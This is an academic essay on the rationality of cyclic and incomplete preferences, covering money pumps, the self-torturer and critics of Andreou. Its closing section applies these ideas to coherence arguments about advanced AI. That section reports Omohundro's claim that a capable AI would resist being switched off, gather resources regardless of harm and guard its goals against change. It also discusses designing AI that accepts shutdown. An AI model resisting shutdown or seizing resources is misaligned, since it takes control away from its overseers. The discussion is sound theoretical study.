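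Williamson's argument relies on what he calls the Weak Planning Perspective, the principle that a rational agent who makes a plan should carry it out if she later deliberates in a situation the plan envisaged, with the same preferences and beliefs. He adds that anyone who rejects this principle should reject cyclic preferences as irrational, because money pumps show that an agent can rationally keep such preferences only if she can make plans and carry them out. If Williamson is right about that and Gustafsson is right about resoluteness, cyclic preferences cannot be defended as rational.

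Andreou tried to set aside the question of whether the preferences are rational, saying that for her purposes they need only be "at least seemingly rationally innocent". Williamson doubts that she can, because someone who sees that his preferences lead to ruin, and thinks them irrational for that reason, can hardly identify with them. In that case, a foreign force is again moving him.

In her published reply in *Self-Control and Planning*, Andreou (2024) questions the Weak Planning Perspective itself. Her wider view suggests a reason, though this too is an inference. She thinks earlier intentions bind an agent only where he needs them to avoid defeating himself. If Williamson stops after eleven days instead of ten, he has departed from his plan without any change in his preferences or beliefs, but he still has 19 days to write the paper, so it's hard to see what he has done wrong. To keep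 his preferences without disaster, he must be able to stop in good time, which is a weaker ability than being able to stop where he planned. In the pump that opens with a request for a dollar, Alex doesn't need a plan.

Williamson reads her book as stricter than this. On his reading, an agent may depart from a plan for a given reason only if the agent could act on that kind of reason every time and still reach an acceptable result. The eleventh day of Zelda fails that test, because "I would rather play" would be just as good a reason on day 12 and every day after. Williamson considers this test a version of the Weak Planning Perspective, so Andreou's doubts about that principle suggest she would not accept his reading without qualification.

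### Whether preferences are enough

Thoma agrees with Andreou that rationality applies to whole series of choices, and that it can require an agent to act against a preference. She objects that anyone who accepts both claims no longer needs categories such as "great" and "terrible", because preferences can serve the same purpose.

Andreou grants that some rules based on preferences are too permissive. Thomas Schwartz proposed one in 1972 that lets an agent choose anything in a loop as long as no option outside the loop competes with it. Suppose Alex can end up with an A, a B, a C, or a C less $3. He prefers an A to a B, a B to a C less $3, and still prefers a C less $3 to an A. (The dollar or two that the A and the B would cost him in the original pump doesn't change the pattern.) The wasteful outcome, a C less $3, is therefore part of a loop, and Schwartz's rule permits it.

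The uncovered-choice rule, which comes from Nicholas Miller's work on tournaments and majority voting in 1980, is stricter. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", an option Y covers an option X when Y ≻ X and, for every available option Z, if X ≻ Z then Y ≻ Z. A rational agent may choose only options that no other option covers. The thought behind the rule is that Y beats X directly and also does at least as well against everything else, so there is no reason to settle for X. For Alex it works out like this:

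| Option | Alex prefers it to | Alex prefers to it | Does another option cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C, C less $3 | No: he prefers neither of them to B |
| B | C, C less $3 | A | No: he does not prefer A to C |
| C | A, C less $3 | B | No: he does not prefer B to A |
| C less $3 | A | B, C | Yes: he prefers C to it, and also prefers C to A |

The rule permits A, B and C and forbids only the wasteful outcome. Gustafsson shows that the same rule fails if the agent applies it afresh at each choice. By the third trade only the A and the C less $3 remain. The full-price C that covered the wasteful outcome is no longer available, so the rule now requires Alex to trade. Thoma avoids this by applying the rule once, to every outcome Alex could have reached over the series. She therefore has to give up separability, as Andreou does.

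The rule also helps the self-torturer. He prefers setting 20 to setting 1,000 and to the other agonising settings that he ranks below 1,000, so 20 covers 1,000. The rule even forbids him to stay at 0 if he prefers 20 both to 0 and to every high setting that he ranks below 0, because 20 then covers 0. Some option always remains uncovered, and Thoma expects the uncovered settings to be among those he finds good or great, if his attitudes fit together. She uses this to argue against Andreou's claim that, without categories, every setting in the loop would be equally permissible.

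Andreou's categories would still be useful if some uncovered option fell into a needlessly low category. The only such cases Thoma can think of involve someone who, for instance, prefers an option she finds merely okay to one she finds great. Either the preference or the appraisal must then be mistaken.

Thoma's other argument starts from the claim that preferences can be mistaken. People usually begin deliberating with considerations for and against each option, rather than a preference between complete options, and they can combine these considerations wrongly. If Alex came to prefer a C less $3 to a C, he would still be foolish to pay, because he wants the money and gets nothing for it. Behavioural economists who try to work out what people would choose by their own standards also treat some actual preferences as errors. But people also reach verdicts such as "great" late in deliberation,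 and someone could mistakenly put a C less $3 in a higher category than a C. Thoma concludes that partial attitudes, such as wanting less pain or more money, are the ultimate standard for instrumental rationality. Preferences and categories only summarise these attitudes, and if preferences summarise them well enough, categories are redundant.

Judging from her book, Andreou could accept much of this, since her principle P already relies on a partial attitude. She has more reason to resist the claim that preferences are a good enough summary. For the self-torturer, the uncovered-choice rule depends on how he compares every pair of 1,001 settings, 500,500 comparisons in all, yet he can tell that setting 1,000 is terrible without making any of them. Thoma could reply that the setting is terrible because of the pain, and that a partial attitude to pain is enough to explain why he should avoid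 it.

Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice*, also examines whether categorial appraisals can play the part Andreou gives them when preferences form a loop like the self-torturer's. Andreou requires the self-torturer to end up "squarely" within the highest category. An obvious objection is that some settings will be borderline cases of being squarely great, and he passes through them one imperceptible step at a time. Her published view suggests that she needs no exact last setting, since he meets the requirement by stopping well inside the range. But the requirement still gives him no definite point at which he must refuse the next setting.

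### Whether one step in the loop is a mistake

Thoma and Tenenbaum both take the self-torturer's preferences seriously, but defenders of the standard theory don't have to. That theory, which Matthew Adler calls the "classical model" in his 2025 review of Andreou's book, holds that preferences are rational if and only if they are complete and transitive. Budolfson sets out a reply on its behalf, building on Arntzenius and McCarthy's argument that some step on the dial must do more harm than good. In his version, the first $10,000 means a great deal to a poor man, but each further $10,000 means less, while each step adds about as much suffering as the last, so at some point the extra money is no longer worth the extra pain.

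For illustration, suppose each step adds one unit of pain, and the money the man has at setting n is worth 20√n units to him. His overall gain is then 20√n − n, which is 0 at setting 0, peaks at 100 units at setting 100, falls back to 0 at setting 400 and is about −368 at setting 1,000. A man with these values should not prefer 101 to 100, so the loop breaks there. Budolfson points out that economists reason the same way when they set a tax to stop pollution at the level beyond which more of it does net harm. The comparison is awkward for Andreou because she used pollution as an example of rational cyclic preferences. Budolfson adds that the standard theory also explains her categories, since the settings around the peak are the ones the man will call fantastic.

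But Budolfson also describes a case that helps Andreou. A technician starts the man at the best setting and gives him a single choice, to stay there or be paid $10,000 to move up one step. The man knows staying is better for him overall, but it still seems reasonable for him to prefer the $10,000, because he would gain something significant and lose something insignificant. With the numbers above, the step gives him money worth 0.9975 units and one unit of pain, a net loss of 0.0025. If that preference is rational, every step in the loop can be rational even though a best setting exists. Andreou argues in her book that preferences can rationally form a loop even where the facts about which options are better do not.

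Budolfson asks what could justify such a preference. He suggests that it is rational to prefer one option to another if the first is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any other. Critics will say that this principle leads people into disaster by small steps. That objection is weaker against Andreou, because her account has separate requirements meant to stop the agent before disaster.

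Andreou recognises a tension within her own view. She holds that if X is better than Y for an agent, rationality advises against choosing Y from any finite set that includes X. That seems to count against preferring the extra step. According to Budolfson, she argues that the conflict is only apparent. One possible resolution, inferred here from the wording of her condition, is that it applies only to choices, since she allows that a preference can be rational when acting on it is not. On that reading, however, the man in the single-choice case should turn down the $10,000. The case would still support the rationality of his preference, but it would lose much of its appeal, because most people who share the preference would also take the money.

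Budolfson's last objection applies even if Andreou is right about all this. The man may sample every setting beforehand and still not know what it would be like to live with that much pain or money. He may be in the early part of the fantastic range without being able to tell. Andreou's condition permits him to stop there, but Budolfson argues that it would be irrational to stop while things are still improving and he has no good evidence that he has reached the top category. Budolfson advises continuing until one can tell that the best point has passed, and then stopping.

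He compares this to a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. Each day the player can stop or stay in, and staying in pays $10,000 until the day count reaches the number, after which it costs $100 a day. The player should obviously stay in until the first loss. The self-torturer gets no such clear signal and can't turn the dial back, so the advice depends on his ability to notice when he starts losing. With the invented numbers, he has lost only about 5 of his 100 units if he notices by setting 150, but by setting 400 he has lost them all.

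We can again infer a reply from Andreou's view, which is that her condition specifies where a rational agent may end up, not how to get there. Whichever theory is correct, an agent who is unsure which settings are great has to act on his evidence, and Budolfson admits that the standard theory's advice to choose the best setting is no easier to follow. Andreou would probably be less willing to accept the larger picture he offers her, on which perfectly coherent preferences would serve an agent best if he had unlimited time and attention, and incoherent ones are rational only because real people have limits. In her 2023 discussion of Tenenbaum, Andreou attributes the self-torturer's inability to maximize to the nature of his ends. If she is right, a man who wanted the same things and had unlimited powers of calculation would still have to settle for a setting even though he preferred another.

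## What the view implies for the claim that advanced AI must have coherent preferences

Budolfson suggests that coherent preferences would best serve an agent with unlimited time and attention. Since about 2007, some researchers have made a similar argument about AI. They argue that AI systems will come to have coherent preferences as they grow more capable, because incoherent ones would lead them to waste resources.

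### From sure losses to expected utility

The argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system will avoid sure losses.
2. An agent with disorderly preferences is open to sure losses.
3. So a sufficiently capable AI system will have orderly preferences.
4. If its preferences also meet two further conditions, which concern risk, it will act as if it maximises expected utility. That is, it will act as if it gave each possible outcome a value, multiplied that value by the outcome's probability, and chose whatever had the highest total.

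The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this claim in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste time and energy, even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Omohundro thought that competition pushes agents out of such habits because rivals profit from finding them. Rivals can exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but an AI system that could rewrite itself would, he argued, look for every possible weakness and remove it, if that did not take too many resources. He concluded that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, since it could then play no more games, and would gather resources regardless of whom it hurt.

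Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, makes a longer case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Besides a loop much like Alex's, he gives an example that bears on step 4. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, where heads pays nothing and tails lets the person play. Suppose a switch determines which option the person gets on tails, and it starts at the $1 million. Before the toss, someone with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back. Either way, they would have done better to leave the switch alone.

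Yudkowsky says in a note that these are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. His conclusion is also about how an AI system would look from outside. If people cannot see a powerful system wasting things it wants, they may as well treat its preferences as coherent, even if they are incoherent in ways too subtle for people to notice.

### Keeping the loop without the loss

Andreou's account challenges step 2. A program that buys computers and has Alex's preferences would refuse the last of the three trades if it followed Andreou's principle P, which forbids plain waste. It would keep its cyclic preferences and avoid the loss. A resolute program could do the same. Step 2 therefore holds only for agents that act on their preferences at every choice.

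The program can follow P through those trades only if it keeps a record of what it has given up, which is easy for software. A rule like P would also handle the switch, because someone who pays to move it and then pays to move it back has less money and nothing in return.

This application to AI is an inference from Andreou's work. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry does not discuss AI, and its examples of disorderly preferences concern people and human communities. The entry is about how agents can serve their own concerns over time, which is a different question from what preferences a manufactured agent will have.

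Elliott Thornley draws the same distinction in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Philosophers who use money pumps usually conclude that rational agents must have orderly preferences, while writers on AI safety conclude that advanced AI systems will have them. The first conclusion is a norm and the second is a prediction, and neither implies the other. An AI system might violate a norm of rationality, or its training might happen to give it orderly preferences that no norm required.

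This difference weakens the force of Gustafsson's main objection to Andreou, that it is irrational to act against one's preferences. The objection may be right about rationality, but a program that refuses the third trade loses nothing by its supposed irrationality, and step 1 is only the claim that capable systems avoid sure losses. To use the objection, a defender of the prediction would have to claim that capable systems avoid every kind of irrationality, including kinds that cause them no loss. That is a much stronger claim, and competition does not obviously support it.

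### Gaps are easier to protect than loops

Thornley's title refers to a mistake he finds in many papers and posts on AI safety. They cite theorems that supposedly show that any agent who does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. According to Thornley, none of the cited theorems shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences are complete, transitive and meet the two conditions on risk. It does not concern losses. The "complete class theorem", which Yudkowsky took to be the real argument for expected utility, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

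That leaves the money pump arguments, whose premises one can reject. Thornley concentrates on incomplete preferences. His example is an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. The agent might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar through two swaps that its preferences allowed.

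But the agent's preferences did not require either swap. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar will not accept the egg alone. For Larry, who bought a football and then decided to stay at home with his children, the policy matches Andreou's advice. He passed up fatherhood for $200, so he should not now choose it for $400.

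The policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that the agent's preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the policy rules out a remaining option because the agent ranks it below something it gave up. If the agent liked all the other remaining options even less, then by transitivity it would rank them below what it gave up too. Everything still available would be worse than something it could have had earlier, and an agent with foresight would not have reached that point.

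This defence does not extend to Alex. He trades his C and a dollar for a B, and so turns down a C with $100. The policy then forbids him to take an A with $98, because he prefers the C with $100. So he keeps the B and turns down the A. Suppose the dealer now offers him a C for another dollar. The policy forbids him to accept, because he ranks a C with $98 below the C with $100 he gave up. It also forbids him to refuse, because he ranks the B with $99 below the A he has just turned down. Principle P does better here, because it lets him keep the B. But it sometimes requires Alex to pass up a trade he prefers, which Thornley's agent never has to do.

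Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves similar results under weaker assumptions. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences, and may then pick any of them that was not worse than another of them from an earlier standpoint. Petersen shows that agents who follow the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The rule does not require fully transitive preferences, but it excludes any loop that contains a strict preference. So it protects Kay, who cannot rank a beach vacation against a painting course, but not Alex or the self-torturer.

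Petersen had a practical reason to care about gaps, because Thornley has proposed using them to design an AI system that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that gaps would lead such a system into dominated strategies, and Petersen's results answer that objection. Designers might want to build incomplete preferences into such a system, whereas Andreou defends them as preferences that people already have.

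### Whether a careful agent looks orderly anyway

Thornley did not persuade Yudkowsky. In a comment quoted in *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, Yudkowsky asked for an example of something an agent does that is incoherent yet not dominated. One could similarly reply to Andreou that an agent that reliably avoids losses may behave just as if its preferences were orderly, in which case it hardly matters whether they are cyclic.

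Suppose that on three separate days someone offers Alex one of two computers for free. He takes type A over type B, then B over C, and then C over A. No ranking of the three types fits these choices, but he has paid nothing and has three computers, so he has not lost anything.

The rejoinder is stronger when the choices involve money. In Yudkowsky's illustration of the general point, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange, makes three trades at inconsistent rates, and ends with five apples and an orange. Something similar can happen to Alex even if he never trades in a circle. Suppose he would get a type B computer on Monday, a C on Tuesday and an A on Wednesday for free, but each day he can pay a dollar to get the type he prefers to the free one. If he pays every time, he spends $3 and ends up with an A, a B and a C, which he would have got for free if he had never paid.

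If Alex applies P to the whole week, he must turn down at least one of these upgrades. Suppose he pays on Monday and Tuesday and refuses on Wednesday. He has then paid for an A over a B and for a B over a C, but not for a C over an A. Someone who ranked them A, B, C would do the same. So the rejoinder is partly right, because the more of his life Alex treats as a single series, the less often his cyclic preferences will show in what he buys.

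But the ranking he appears to have depends on the order of the offers. If Wednesday's offer had come first, he could have paid to get a C instead of an A, then paid to get an A instead of a B, and then refused to pay to get a B instead of a C. He would then appear to rank them C, A, B. An observer could fit a ranking to either week, but anyone who used the first week's ranking to predict the second week would be wrong about the first offer. This matters to people who want to predict what an AI system will do next.

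We can always call Alex coherent if we take his preferences to rank whole histories instead of computers and money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent might value that exact history above every other. Even an Alex who pays $3 to end up with the computer he started with is then coherent, but calling him so doesn't help us predict what he will do. AI Impacts adds that coherence does not logically require an agent to pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Nor does a loop in its preferences make an agent harmless. Alex always wants more money, whichever computer he has, and an AI system with a loop among its other preferences could still want resources or resist being switched off.

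Petersen considers the same rejoinder for gaps under the name "trammelling", the worry that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality will gradually come to act as if it had filled them in. Suppose a mule that cannot rank hay against water sets off towards the hay. An observer can now predict where it will end up, but cannot conclude that it prefers hay, since it could just as well have set off towards the water. For agents that do not know what choices lie ahead, Petersen proves that no gaps fill in unless new options appear, and that even then the number of mutually unranked options limits how far the process can go. This may be less reassuring for the shutdown proposal than it sounds, because an AI system will carry out whatever plan it arbitrarily settles on, so its designers need every plan it might settle on to be safe.

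### What training and competition would remove

None of this shows that AI systems will have loops or gaps in their preferences. Training that penalised losses might remove a loop, or it might instead teach the system to refuse the last trade, since either change would prevent the loss. Andreou's work gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

Omohundro's argument gives some reason to expect an advanced AI's cyclic preferences to disappear, but its strength depends on how much harm they do. They do very little if nobody finds them or is in a position to exploit them. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, as in Condorcet's paradox, and companies in competitive markets keep using them. Coherent preferences also offer no protection against fraud, threats or better-informed traders, so a developer might help a system more by improving its knowledge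 of markets than by making its preferences coherent.

A system with a loop in its preferences would not necessarily remove it. If Alex could design his own successor, he would have to reverse one of his three preferences to break the loop, say the one for a C over an A. The successor might then pay a dollar to get an A instead of a C, which Alex would consider paying to be worse off. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to guard their present goals against change, and a system that did so might guard the loop too. It could avoid the losses with a smaller change, by adding a rule like P.

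There is still a case for describing capable systems in terms of orderly preferences. A contributor to the online discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that if people's only concept of preference allowed loops, they would need to invent one that did not, because a loop-free concept is far more useful for thinking about systems that choose by predicting the effects of their actions. This is a reason to use the loop-free concept as a first approximation, but it does not show how closely a particular system fits it.

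Experiments on language models could help to settle that, but they would need to test more than pairwise choices. A researcher can find a loop by asking a model to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A, many times and in varied wording. To find a gap, the researcher can improve one option slightly, as Thornley does with the extra dollar, and see whether the model still has no settled choice. To learn whether the model would lose anything, the researcher has to offer it a series of trades, with the earlier ones still in view, and see whether it refuses the one that would complete the loss. A model could choose in a loop when asked about pairs and still refuse that trade, which would make it the kind of agent whose rationality Andreou defends.
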